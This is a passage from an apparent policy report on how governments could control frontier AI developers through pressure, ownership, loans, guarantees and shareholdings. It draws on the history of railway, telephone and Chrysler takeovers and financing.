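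Their reasons are also in tension. If models are nearly interchangeable and free ones lag by only months, a government could download a good one and run it for far less than the cost of two companies. Owning the companies matters most if what they build next will be important and dangerous, but in that case it makes little sense to wait for them to fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants public ownership now.

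The condition had not been met by December 2026. Anthropic earned an operating margin of 15 per cent in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. OpenAI was under more strain but was not about to run out of money.

### Pressure without ownership

A government that mainly wants to stop certain activities or see models before their public release may not need to own a developer. Several events in 2026 tested how much a government could achieve through pressure alone.

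Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms, and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label let the government put pressure on Anthropic without buying a share. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) observed that the dispute was about who may set the limits on military use.

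The government went further in June and had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, a model the company had judged ready for release. Officials believed that users could bypass its safeguards, and press reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted the government. Anthropic considered the problem limited. There was no settled law on who should decide, so officials and companies improvised. An executive order the same month created a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release, but no power to block their release.

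In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which handles US code-breaking, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies replied in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

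Without paying for any of it, the government delayed a release and punished a supplier, and its concerns probably helped bring about the new limits on cryptography findings. It had less success when it wanted a developer to keep operating but change how it did so.

*The Cairo Review* describes this as the start of "soft nationalization," a gradual increase in state control over companies that stay private. (Thierer, at the R Street Institute, uses "soft" to mean government shareholdings.) First the government gains information through tests and reports. It may then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later involve developers in military and intelligence work and claim priority use of their capacity. It would take ownership only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. *The Cairo Review* predicts that China will steer its developers with data rules, public contracts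 and access to computing, because a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs.

Soft control works best on models that already exist. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces Anthropic to hand over its current model and finds within a year that others have overtaken it. The government then demands the newest model, which refuses some tasks because Anthropic trained it to. Now the government has to order a model that doesn't exist yet, and it can't specify in technical terms what it wants. No contract can fully describe next year's model, so the residual control in Hart's theory matters here.

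Ownership would therefore add most when a government wants to decide what a developer trains or how much it spends on safety. An owner can appoint managers who care about safety and give them the budget for it, although the researchers can still resign.

Government ownership would also remove a check on the government. In the dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic, a private company, refused to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the managers who refused, and then only Congress, the courts and staff willing to resign could have resisted.

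## What do railways and telephone networks show about public ownership?

Governments have bought whole railway and telephone networks. In at least one case, the price was larger relative to the state's budget than the price of a frontier AI developer would be today, so high cost alone doesn't rule out public ownership. States had more trouble funding investment in the years after a purchase than paying for the purchase itself, because the network then had to compete with everything else in the budget.

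| Takeover | What the owners received | Who then decided investment and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Prussian railways, from 1879 | Fixed yearly interest, or cash and government bonds | The state, with limits on raising freight rates |
| British telephones, 1912 | £12.5 million, set by arbitration | The Post Office, then a government department |
| US railways, 1917 to 1920 | A yearly rent equal to their recent average profit | A federal director general |
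| US telephones, 1918 to 1919 | Their usual interest and dividends | The Postmaster General |
| French railways, 1938 | 49 per cent of a new joint company | The joint company, under a state majority |
| British railways, 1948 | About £900 million of government-guaranteed stock | A public commission, under ministers and a tribunal |

### Prussia buys its railways

In early 1879 Prussia, the largest German state, had about 18,500 km of railways. The state owned 5,255 km and managed another 3,852 km for private owners, according to Yamada's *The Nationalisation of Railways in Germany* (1987, in Japanese). Private companies ran the rest. That autumn the cabinet asked parliament for the power and money to buy four companies with a combined 3,364 km of line.

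The cabinet's case, available in English as Railroad Gazette's *The Argument for State Railroad Ownership* (1880), rested mainly on the failure of regulation. Officials could order a company to lay a second track or remove a level crossing, but they often did not enforce the rules because the expense might ruin the company, and its collapse would hurt every business along the line. The cabinet argued that supervision strict enough to protect the public would leave private investors with no reason to invest.

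The cabinet also considered splitting ownership from operation. If the state owned the lines and leased them out, a tenant would have little reason to maintain track that it would soon hand back. If the state managed lines that private shareholders owned, it would have to serve both the shareholders and the public. The cabinet thought this arrangement worked best when the state paid the owners a fixed yearly rent.

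An 1838 railway law let the government buy any line thirty years after it opened for 25 times its average dividend over the previous five years, as The Spectator explained in October 1879. A company that had paid out 1 million marks a year would therefore cost 25 million. If the state borrowed that money at 4 per cent, it would owe 1 million marks a year in interest, the same amount the shareholders used to receive, and anything it saved by running the lines together would be profit.

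Companies could hold out for a better offer, and shareholders in the Berlin, Potsdam and Magdeburg line rejected the government's by three to one. But the state already controlled so much of the network that The Spectator thought it could crush a company that refused to sell. The cabinet also expected most shareholders to welcome the fixed income the state offered, because dividends had swung widely for a decade.

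*Full steam ahead* (Buchner and Jopp, 2019) calls this first wave of railway purchases the biggest financial transaction in German history up to that time. For profitable lines, the state took over management at once, paid shareholders fixed interest and kept the right to buy the company outright later. For weak lines, it bought the shares quickly with cash or bonds. Ministers kept each bid secret until they judged the share price suitable. The paper found that insiders did trade on the Berlin exchange, but only in a very short period.

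According to Yamada's figures, Prussia raised about 1.6 billion marks from railway bonds between 1879 and 1892, about 1.75 times the state's entire 1879 revenue of 914 million marks. Buying Anthropic at $2.2 trillion would cost the US government about 40 per cent of one year's federal revenue.

The railways could carry that debt because they made money. Their income exceeded their ordinary spending by about 58 million marks in 1879 and by 472 million in 1900, when they brought in 48 per cent of all state revenue. Parliament had wanted the surplus to go towards the railway debt, but the general budget was constantly in deficit. Laws passed in 1897 and 1903 eventually settled the matter.

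Parliament also attached conditions to the purchase. It restricted the government's power to raise freight rates, and in 1882 it set up advisory councils. Chambers of commerce, farmers and manufacturers chose some of the members, who had a strong influence on timetables and rates.

Politics influenced what the state built. In seven years it added 3,870 km of local lines, which pleased landowners and local businesses, but only 118 km of main lines. The Spectator thought politics had driven the whole project. It expected few savings, because existing state lines needed twice as many workers as private ones for the same work, and believed that the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted the railways to bind the new German Empire together.

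### France and Britain take over losses

France divided the cost of its railways from the beginning. Under a law of 1842, the state paid for the land, the roadbed, the bridges and the tunnels. Private companies laid the rails, supplied the trains and ran the lines under concessions. Railroad Gazette's translator notes that a French line was to become state property when its concession ended, after about a century.

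The French state acted sooner. It repeatedly lent money to insolvent railway companies. *Ownership of Railway Stock in France and the United States, 1840-1940* doubts that governments did this to protect small savers, because institutions held blocks of shares large enough to control the managers. In 1938 the state merged the main companies into the SNCF, taking 51 per cent and leaving the old companies with 49 per cent until the end of 1982. The state could acquire control cheaply because the companies were losing money, but it then had to deal with their deficits.

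Britain nationalised its four main railway companies on 1 January 1948. Shareholders received government-guaranteed stock that paid 3 per cent interest, in an amount based on the market price of their shares. The new British Transport Commission owed £27 million a year in interest on about £900 million of stock, regardless of how the railways performed.

The commission had limited control over its fares and investment. A tribunal had to approve its fares, and in 1952 ministers stopped an increase outside London. The government also rationed steel and investment after the war, so the railways kept using worn-out equipment. A full modernisation plan came only in 1955, at a cost of £1.24 billion, more than the government had paid for the companies. By then lorries and cars were taking away the traffic that was supposed to pay for it.

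### Control without purchase in the United States

The United States helped build its railways with land grants and bonds but did not run the national network until the First World War. Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* describes how the government took over on 28 December 1917 without taking title to the property. It rented the lines, much as the Prussian cabinet had recommended for railways that the state managed but did not own.

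U.S. Congress (1918) authorised the president to guarantee each railway company annual compensation equal to its average net operating income over the three years to June 1917. A company that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would get $10 million a year, whatever happened to its traffic.

William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the network as director general. According to Martorelli (2024) in the magazine Financial History, he staffed the administration with experienced railway managers and told them to set aside loyalty to their own companies. He could also approve new rates without the usual lengthy hearings. In 1918 he raised freight rates by about a quarter, but wages and other costs rose faster, and federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

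After the war, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years. The law required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the peace, and Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* reports that he doubted private owners would make the huge investments the network needed. He had a reasonable point about timing, because a manager with 21 months left has little reason to start a five-year building programme. Congress refused, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, along with a six-month profit guarantee and more than $530 million in federal money, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* shows that the agency stayed open until 1939 to settle the accounts.

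*U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* describes a network that worked efficiently under government control and gained from new construction. Martorelli calls government control reasonably successful but controversial, and notes that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War.

The government also took control of the telephone system, for a shorter time. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who favoured public ownership, controlled it from August 1918 to the end of July 1919. The managers of AT&T, the dominant company, went on running it, and the government promised to cover the company's interest and usual dividend. Burleson raised long-distance charges and introduced a fee for new connections. State regulators sued him over the rates, operators in New England went on strike, and Congress returned the system to its owners. In both industries, the government temporarily had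 full control of operations and paid the owners roughly their usual returns. It acquired no assets, and the owners kept any increase in the assets' value.

### Britain's telephones

The British government bought the country's telephone system cheaply because it had limited the length of the private company's licence. From 1880, telephone companies could operate only under 31-year licences from the Postmaster General. The Post Office took over the long-distance lines in 1896, and in 1905 it agreed to acquire the rest of the National Telephone Company's system when the licence ran out, according to Archives Hub's *Post Office and British Telecommunications Public Corporations*.

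The Post Office took over the National Telephone Company at midnight on 31 December 1911, and arbitration over the price began the following June, according to BT's *Private and municipal telephone companies*. The company had about 18,000 staff and half a million telephones. The arbitrators valued the plant at what it had cost to build, minus depreciation. Under the 1905 agreement, the Post Office paid almost nothing for goodwill or future profits. The Press' *National Telephone Company* (1913) reported an award of £12,515,000, or about £25 for each telephone. Investors had hoped for more, and the company's stock fell by £30 to £109.

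EBSCO, a reference publisher, suggests that many supporters of the takeover did not expect much improvement but saw no alternative, given how badly British telephones compared with those abroad.

### Why British Telecom couldn't borrow

A public corporation's power to borrow may not free it from yearly budgets, because the government can limit how much it borrows. The Treasury did this to British Telecom, a public corporation that Parliament separated from the Post Office in 1981. Any loan British Telecom took out counted towards the public sector borrowing requirement, the total that the government and its bodies needed to borrow in a year. Ministers were trying to reduce that total to bring down inflation.

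In late 1980 the industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, set British Telecom's external financing limit for 1981–82 at £180 million, against planned investment of more than £2 billion (*British Telecommunications Bill*, in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). British Telecom would have needed to borrow another £200 million to raise that investment by a tenth, more than the entire limit. The limits also changed from year to year and within a year. Joseph described £180 million as a substantial increase, but in March 1981 the government raised the limit for the year then ending from £78 million to £225 million, so the £180 million limit was a cut by the time it took effect.

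Customers made up the difference. In July 1982 Joseph's successor, Patrick Jenkin, told Parliament that about 90 per cent of that year's £2.2 billion investment came from telephone charges, which had risen steeply (Hansard (1982)). He added that investment was no higher than in 1975–76. The company was still spending heavily. According to a debate in Hansard (1981), its programme was the largest in the country, at £5 million a day. But hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a telephone line. The borrowing limit slowed investment and moved much of the cost from lenders, who would have been repaid over decades, to customers paying that year's phone bills.

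This was an accounting rule that the government could have changed. Critics in another Hansard (1981) debate complained that the Treasury chose to count all of British Telecom's outside borrowing, whatever its source. In an April 1981 debate (Hansard, 1981), one speaker argued that long-term capital should pay for long-term investment, and that raising charges further would be unfair to customers. In 1982 ministers considered letting the company issue its own "Buzby bond", named after a cartoon bird in its advertisements. The Treasury rejected it because it did not believe that bondholders would bear any real risk, since the state would surely pay if British Telecom failed.

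Whether the public borrowing limit applied depended on who controlled the borrower. Joseph explained that a partnership between British Telecom and private companies could borrow outside the limit if British Telecom did not control it. The government therefore had to give up control to get the investment off its books. Jenkin announced in 1982 that the government would sell up to 51 per cent of British Telecom's shares, and that once it had sold half, the company's board would decide how much to borrow.

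### Other reasons for the sale

The government sold 50.2 per cent of British Telecom in November 1984 for £3,916 million. Historians and participants disagree about how much the borrowing limit contributed to the sale.

The economist John Kay thinks financing was decisive in the privatisation of BT. He says in *How the market proved no panacea for BT* that the sale came about "almost by accident", because the network needed digital exchanges and the government would not borrow to buy them. Parker (2004) also points to investment the government felt unable to fund, but adds that new technology had weakened the case for a monopoly. Nigel Lawson, who helped to design the policy as a Treasury minister, insisted that privatisation had been central to the Conservatives' plans from the start.

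*The Privatisation of British Telecom (1984)*, a case study from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes several other motives. Ministers believed that managers who answered to shareholders would cut waste. They wanted more people to own shares, partly because shareholders would be less likely to vote for a Labour Party that promised to renationalise. They also offered free shares to employees, more than 90 per cent of whom accepted, which weakened the unions' opposition. The sale also improved the public accounts, because the Treasury recorded asset sales as negative spending, according to *The Official History of Privatisation Vol II*.

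The borrowing limit probably explains the timing of the sale and why sceptical officials came to support it, since Lawson said that the failure of the Buzby bond helped to change their minds. Ministers' belief in private ownership explains why they preferred selling the company to rewriting an accounting rule. They sold British Gas in 1986 using the same model, although it had no comparable need for outside money.

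The state kept some control over British Telecom after the sale. The company's licence required it to serve the whole country and maintain the emergency number, and the government held a golden share. A new regulator, Oftel, limited increases in the company's main prices to at least 3 percentage points below inflation. If inflation was 5 per cent, prices could rise by 2 per cent. Oftel later tightened the formula to 4.5 points and then 7.5. The state could still limit what customers paid, but it no longer decided how much the company invested.

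It is less clear whether the sale solved the investment problem. John Redwood wrote in *Why I made the case for telecom privatisation* that investment "went up a lot" afterwards, though he had helped to design the policy as an adviser to Margaret Thatcher. Kay credits competition and new technology for most of the improvement in British telecoms, and says that British Telecom did poorly as a private company.

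### How far AI resembles a railway

Railway track lasts for decades, but the chips that account for most of the cost of an AI data centre last about six years. If a $100 billion railway wears out evenly over forty years, its owner must spend $2.5 billion a year to replace it, while the owner of $100 billion of chips must spend almost $17 billion a year. Thirty-year bonds might be a sensible way for a government to buy a railway, but if it bought chips with them, it would still be paying for the chips 24 years after scrapping them.

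Rationing would therefore damage a public AI developer much more than a railway. Britain delayed modernising its railways for seven years after nationalisation, and the trains kept running. A public AI developer that could not buy chips for seven years would have no up-to-date equipment. Its budget would need protection through every election and every round of spending cuts, while a railway needs that protection only occasionally.

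Monopoly also made public ownership easier. British Telecom could charge its customers for nine-tenths of its investment because they had no alternative, and Prussian merchants had similarly little choice once the state owned the main lines. Customers who dislike a public AI developer's prices can switch to a foreign rival or download an open-weight model. The British railways after 1948 may be the closest parallel, because their customers could also leave, and the state ended up covering the losses.

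The old pricing rules would also be hard to apply to AI companies. A price of 25 times the average dividend would be zero for a company that has never paid a dividend. The American wartime formula would give OpenAI no rent, because the company loses money. The British telephone formula paid only for physical plant, and Anthropic rents most of its computing equipment. All three would produce a very low price for a company that investors value at a trillion dollars or more, and US courts would be unlikely to accept any of them as just compensation. Britain and Prussia got good terms because they had written them into law or a licence decades earlier, but no frontier developer holds a licence with an end date.

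A data centre's buildings and power supply resemble a railway in that they last about twenty years and stay in one place. They make up roughly 30 per cent of the price of a gigawatt site. A state could buy them with long-term bonds and spread the cost over their life, as Prussia did with its lines. But if private developers still owned the chips and trained the models, the state would be in much the same position as France after 1842, when the government paid for the roadbed and private companies ran the trains.

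## What control do state loans and guarantees bring?

Instead of buying an AI developer, a government can lend it money or promise to repay its lenders if it cannot. These state-backed loans cost far less than ownership but give the state less control. A lender can ask for almost anything before it signs and can seize property after a default, but in between it can enforce only the terms of the contract.

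### How a state lends

With a direct loan, the government lends the money and collects the repayments. With a guarantee, private lenders supply the money and the government backs the debt, as Broadcom does for Anthropic's chips. If the government has to pay, it usually takes over the lenders' claim on the borrower's property. In practice the difference can be small. For its large energy loans, the US Department of Energy guarantees money lent by a bank inside the Treasury, so journalists call the same deal a loan or a guarantee.

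The state can attach conditions to either a loan or a guarantee. It can take collateral, which it may seize if the borrower defaults. It can require regular reports, a seat on the board, or covenants, which are promises about conduct, such as paying no dividends or selling no major asset without permission. It can also ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so that taxpayers gain if the company does well.

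A state could use covenants to influence AI safety, for example by requiring outside tests before each release or a minimum safety budget. These are hard to enforce because a lender's usual remedy for a breach is to declare a default and demand its money back. That might bankrupt the developer and leave the state paying its debts, so few borrowers would believe the threat. Paying out the loan in instalments, as Anthropic's TPU lenders do, works better because the state can withhold the next instalment if the developer breaks a covenant.

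### What a guarantee costs and what it is worth

Suppose a government guarantees $100 billion of a developer's debt, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, and selling its equipment after a default would recover 40 per cent of the debt. The government would lose $60 billion if the developer defaulted and nothing otherwise, so the guarantee would cost it $12 billion on average.

Since 1990, US law has required the government to budget for this average cost when it makes the promise. Congress would therefore need to appropriate about $12 billion rather than $100 billion. But the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. With a 30 per cent chance of default and a 20 per cent recovery, the average cost doubles to $24 billion. For AI chips, a slump would probably raise defaults and reduce recoveries at the same time.

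Anthropic's TPU financing gives an idea of what a guarantee is worth to the borrower. Epoch AI treats a 2.75-point gap in interest rates as the upper limit on the value of Broadcom's backing. If that gap applied to all $30 billion of backed debt, it would come to $825 million a year.

The same gap on $100 billion of debt would save a developer at most $2.75 billion a year, or $13.75 billion over five years if it repaid no principal until the end. A government that guaranteed the debt for free would be giving the developer a subsidy of up to that amount. It could ask for a fee, warrants or some control in return, and whether it does depends mostly on how much it wants the project.

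### The Pacific railroads

The United States badly wanted a railroad to the Pacific in 1862, during the Civil War. Congress set the original terms in *An Act To aid in the construction of a railroad*. The new Union Pacific company would build west and meet the Central Pacific, which was building east from California. The government gave both companies public land beside the track and lent them its own bonds, which they could sell for cash. The bonds ran for thirty years at 6 per cent interest, and the companies got $16,000 worth for each mile on the plains, $32,000 on the high ground between the ranges and $48,000 in the mountains.

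In return, the government kept considerable powers. Commissioners had to inspect each 40 miles of track before the company received its land and bonds for that stretch. Mail, troops and munitions had priority on the line. If the company failed to repay, the Treasury could take possession of the railroad. Congress could cut fares once net earnings passed 10 per cent of the line's cost, and it could amend the Act at any time.

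Investors found the original terms unattractive. *The Pacific Railroads and the Government*, an essay from 1878, reports that many of the people the U.S. Congress had named as founders declined to take part because they feared the risk. In 1864 Congress offered better terms.

| | 1862 | 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Land for each mile of track | 6,400 acres | 12,800 acres |
| Government's claim on the railroad | Ahead of other lenders | Behind an equal amount of private bonds |
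| Bonds held back until the whole line was finished | 15 to 25 per cent | None |
| Share of the government's own transport bills that went towards the debt | All | Half |
| Track to finish before each inspection | 40 miles | 20 miles |
| Directors appointed by the president | 2, alongside at least 13 others | 5 out of 20 |

The most expensive concession was letting private bondholders be repaid before the government. Suppose a company borrowed $16,000 a mile from the government and another $16,000 from private investors, then failed, and the line sold for $20,000 a mile. Ignoring interest, the government would have recovered its full $16,000 on the 1862 terms, but only $4,000 on the 1864 terms, because private bondholders would first take $16,000.

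Congress gained three more directors, and at least one government director had to sit on every standing committee. These directors did not prevent one of the largest frauds of the century. Union Pacific insiders hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, to build the line at inflated prices. By one common estimate, it charged $94 million for work that cost $50 million. The insiders kept the difference and left the railroad with the debts. According to HistoryNet, Oakes Ames, a congressman and Union Pacific investor, placed Crédit Mobilier shares with his colleagues to increase the railroad's influence in Washington.

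The five government directors could report to the secretary of the interior, but they had no veto and the other fifteen could outvote them. One government director, the New York congressman James Brooks, had acquired Crédit Mobilier shares himself. The public learned of the scheme from a newspaper in 1872, three years after the line opened. A House committee investigated and reported its findings in *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, and the House censured Ames and Brooks in 1873.

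The inflated bills also weakened the government's power over fares. If the line cost $50 million, Congress could step in once net earnings passed $5 million a year, but with $94 million on the books it had to wait until earnings passed $9.4 million.

### Getting the money back

The government could seize the railroads only if they defaulted, and for thirty years they could hardly default. The Supreme Court ruled in 1875 that the companies owed no interest until the bonds matured, so the Treasury paid the bondholders every six months and waited to be repaid. On a $16,000 loan, a company would eventually owe another $28,800 in interest.

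In the meantime the government was entitled to 5 per cent of each railroad's net earnings. But the U.S. Supreme Court held that the companies could pay interest on their private bonds first. If a railroad earned $2 million and owed $1.95 million in interest to private bondholders, the government could collect only $50,000 of the $100,000 it was due.

In 1878 Congress used a power that no private lender has and changed the law to make the companies pay into a fund for the debt. They sued, and the government won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sinking Fund Cases*, largely because Congress had reserved the right to amend the original Act. But in 1896 the Court rejected the government's claim against the estate of Leland Stanford, a founder and shareholder of the Central Pacific, for his share of that company's debt.

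The Union Pacific went bankrupt in 1893. The government would have had to pay off the private bondholders before it could take the line, so it accepted about $58 million from the buyers in 1897. The Central Pacific agreed in 1899 to pay a similar sum over ten years. Altogether the government had lent nearly $65 million, and it recovered about $63 million of that plus roughly $105 million in interest.

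The arrangement worked tolerably well as a loan, despite late repayment, but badly as a means of control. The government got its railroad and cheap, reliable transport for its troops, but it had little influence over how the companies treated other customers. Farmers in towns with only one line might pay twice as much per ton for a short journey as shippers paid for a longer one on a competitive route. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, and banned "undue or unreasonable preference." That control came from a new law and a staff to enforce it, and it applied to railroads whether or not they had borrowed from the government.

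### India's guarantee and Chrysler's

The authorities in British India had more formal power over their railway companies but got worse results. From 1849 they guaranteed British investors 5 per cent a year on whatever capital a company spent. If a line earned less, Indian taxpayers made up the difference.

If a company spent £10 million on a railway line in India that earned £300,000 a year, the government would pay it another £200,000 a year to bring its return up to the guaranteed 5 per cent. If the company spent £20 million on the same line and earned no more, the government would pay £700,000. Officials could reject routes and expenses, and a government director in London could veto the board's decisions, but the companies had no reason to economise. Lines that early planners expected to cost about £8,000 a mile were costing around £18,000 by the late 1860s. William Massey, who had been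 in charge of India's finances, later told Parliament that investors with a sure 5 per cent didn't care whether their money became bricks or went into the river. From 1869 the government built many new lines itself.

In 1849 the Province of Canada guaranteed interest only on railway lines that were at least half built, and on no more money than the company had already spent. Investors therefore had to risk a good deal of their own money before the state risked any. A company could not pay dividends while it owed any of the guaranteed interest.

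The US government set much stricter terms for the carmaker Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy in 1979. Congress offered to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans if workers, banks, suppliers and others contributed about $2 billion in concessions and new money. A board that included the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had to approve the company's operating plan, and the board released the guarantees in stages. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion under the guarantees and repaid it in 1983, seven years early.

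The government had also taken warrants on 14.4 million Chrysler shares, which it sold for $311 million, or 26 per cent of the amount it had guaranteed. If it could have recovered 40 per cent of the loan in a default, the proceeds were enough to cover the expected loss on a loan with a 43 per cent chance of default. Once the danger had passed, Chrysler's managers had thought the price excessive and asked the government to give up the warrants.

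Chrysler accepted such terms because it had no alternative. The government's influence ended when the company repaid, so even this well-designed guarantee gave it control for only three and a half years. The Pacific railroads could hold out for better terms because the government needed them as much as they needed its money. A government that believes it is racing China to build AI would be in a similarly weak bargaining position.

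### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI briefly seemed to be asking for a guarantee of its own. ITPro's *'Governments should not pick winners or losers'* reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for its chips. A government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," she said. When the interviewer asked, she confirmed that she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

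OpenAI retreated within a day. Friar said the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Sam Altman wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised that there would be no federal bailout of AI.

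Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for the industry, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a January letter to him. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the electrical equipment that data centres need. He suggested that the Department of Energy's loan office could provide some of the money. OpenAI would benefit from cheaper transformers and power lines without making any agreement with the government, and Warren asked whether it would share such gains with the public.

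### Loans for the power supply

The federal government has since lent heavily for electricity. Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear* puts the energy loan office's available lending authority at more than $289 billion. Its biggest deal so far, in February 2026, lent $26.5 billion to two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company, in Georgia and Alabama, to build or upgrade more than 16 GW of power supply. In June the office offered $17.5 billion towards parts for ten nuclear reactors. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) linked that offer to power demand from data centres. In July the office lent up to $3.26 billion for about 100 transmission projects in Texas.

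These loans are cheap. According to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*, the office lends up to 80 per cent of a project's cost for thirty years at three-eighths of a percentage point above the government's borrowing rate. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates in *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) that Southern Company will save more than $300 million a year in interest. The saving is about 1.1 percentage points, much less than the gap on Anthropic's notes, because a regulated utility can already borrow at moderate rates.

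The loan office has used its position to decide what utilities build. It reviewed $104 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden administration and has cancelled, restructured or begun to revise more than $83 billion of them. It rewrote some utility loans to remove wind and solar projects. Its director also said his staff would review each of the hundreds of projects in the Southern Company deal, including those connected to data centres, to make sure they lowered customers' bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*.

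A lender has a lot of control while it still holds much of the money. But when the lender is a state, that control belongs to whoever is in office. After the law changed in 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy rewrote its lending guidance, dropping some greenhouse gas requirements and the requirement to plan benefits for local communities. A later administration could just as easily drop a condition about AI safety.

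These loans go to utilities and power companies, not frontier developers, and none pays for AI chips. Their covenants therefore don't bind the developers that will use the electricity. The government is making AI expansion cheaper and faster, but the only conditions it can enforce through these loans concern power stations and electricity bills.

Some critics argue that the state is also helping the industry without lending it anything. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which use cash or guarantees, and covert ones, which use looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples are a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and an exemption for some data centre bonds from securities rules. "Bailout" is a strong word for measures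 that would help healthy companies too. But if such measures do amount to support, they give the state less control than a guarantee would, because there is no contract in which it could ask for anything in return.

### Open access as the price

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) proposes that, from the start, the state require private infrastructure built on public credit to be open to all customers on fair and equal terms. Otherwise, it argues, the public takes the risk and a few companies get a monopoly. For AI, that would mean offering computing capacity without unjust discrimination between customers, letting users move their data between services, and providing open links to the leading models.

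Congress set some rules for the railroads it subsidised, although Brookings blames it for not setting clear expectations about their conduct. The 1862 Act gave other railroads a right to connect to the line on fair terms, and the 1864 Act banned the subsidised companies from favouring their own business over one another's. But the Acts lacked protection for ordinary shippers and an agency to enforce the rules, and Congress did not provide both until 1887.

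Brookings also counts computing capacity, along with data and algorithms, among the assets that many people can share without using them up. That is wrong for chips, since two customers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. While chips are scarce, the owner of an open data centre would still have to turn customers away, and "equal terms" would need a rule for choosing among them, such as an auction, a queue or a quota for smaller firms.

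Such a duty would help competition. If it had applied to SpaceX's Colossus sites, SpaceX might have found it harder to cut off Anthropic at ninety days' notice. The duty would do little for safety, because a landlord that must serve everyone on equal terms must also serve careless developers. A government that wanted both would have to make access conditional on safety standards.

### Does the borrower gain a hold over the state?

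A large guarantee gives the government a financial interest in keeping the borrower in business. In the earlier example of a $100 billion guarantee with a 40 per cent recovery, suppose the developer is now certain to default unless it gets another $20 billion, which would halve the risk. Refusing costs the government $60 billion. If it lends the money, it has an even chance of losing 60 per cent of $120 billion, or $36 billion on average. Lending therefore saves it $24 billion on average, but leaves it with more at stake the next time the developer is in trouble. This is the soft budget constraint again, except that the state has agreed to it in advance.

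Having a financial interest in the developer could also affect how the government regulates it. If ordering the developer to hold back a dangerous model for six months raised the chance of default from 20 to 30 per cent, the order would cost the government an extra $6 billion on average. Officials might still give the order, but the Treasury would have a new reason to object.

Opponents of a rescue want to settle the matter before a crisis. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances. In October, according to More Perfect Union (2026), House Democrats introduced a resolution that would leave failing AI companies to the ordinary bankruptcy process, but a resolution is easy to abandon in an emergency. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, doubts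 that such an emergency will come, because failure is normal in the technology industry and no company in it is too big to fail in the way banks are. This argument was more convincing before so many lenders, landlords and chip companies came to depend on payments from two developers.

A borrower has less hold over the state when the state can replace it. Nobody else could easily have run Chrysler, but a data centre can take a new tenant. If the government guaranteed the debt on a building and its power supply, but not the developer's own debts, it could let the developer fail and lease the site to a competitor. It could also cover only 80 per cent of the lenders' losses, so that they would still have a reason to check the project themselves. Replacing the developer would work well if one developer had failed through its own mistakes. If demand for AI had collapsed, the government might find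 no new tenant and end up owning an empty data centre.

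## What control do subsidies and government shareholdings bring?

A government can also give a company money that the company never has to repay, or acquire shares in it. Evidence from the chip industry, where governments have done both, mostly suggests that shares are the weaker tool for control, even though shareholders can vote. States have influenced chip companies through conditions on grants, laws and private pressure, and have seldom used their votes. The United States even gave up some control over Intel in August 2025, when it exchanged grants for shares.

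### Taiwan's stake in TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, began in 1987 with about 48 per cent of its capital from the government. The Dutch electronics company Philips took 27.5 per cent and supplied technology. Local businesses bought the rest, some only after ministers pressed them. Few investors believed in the plan to make only chips that other companies had designed.

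The Taiwanese government's most important decision about TSMC was to appoint Morris Chang to run it. Chang had spent 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments, and the government mostly left him alone. This suited the business, because foreign customers had to trust TSMC with their designs and might have avoided a company run by officials. The state later sold most of its shares. Its National Development Fund now owns about 6 per cent of TSMC and holds one of its ten board seats.

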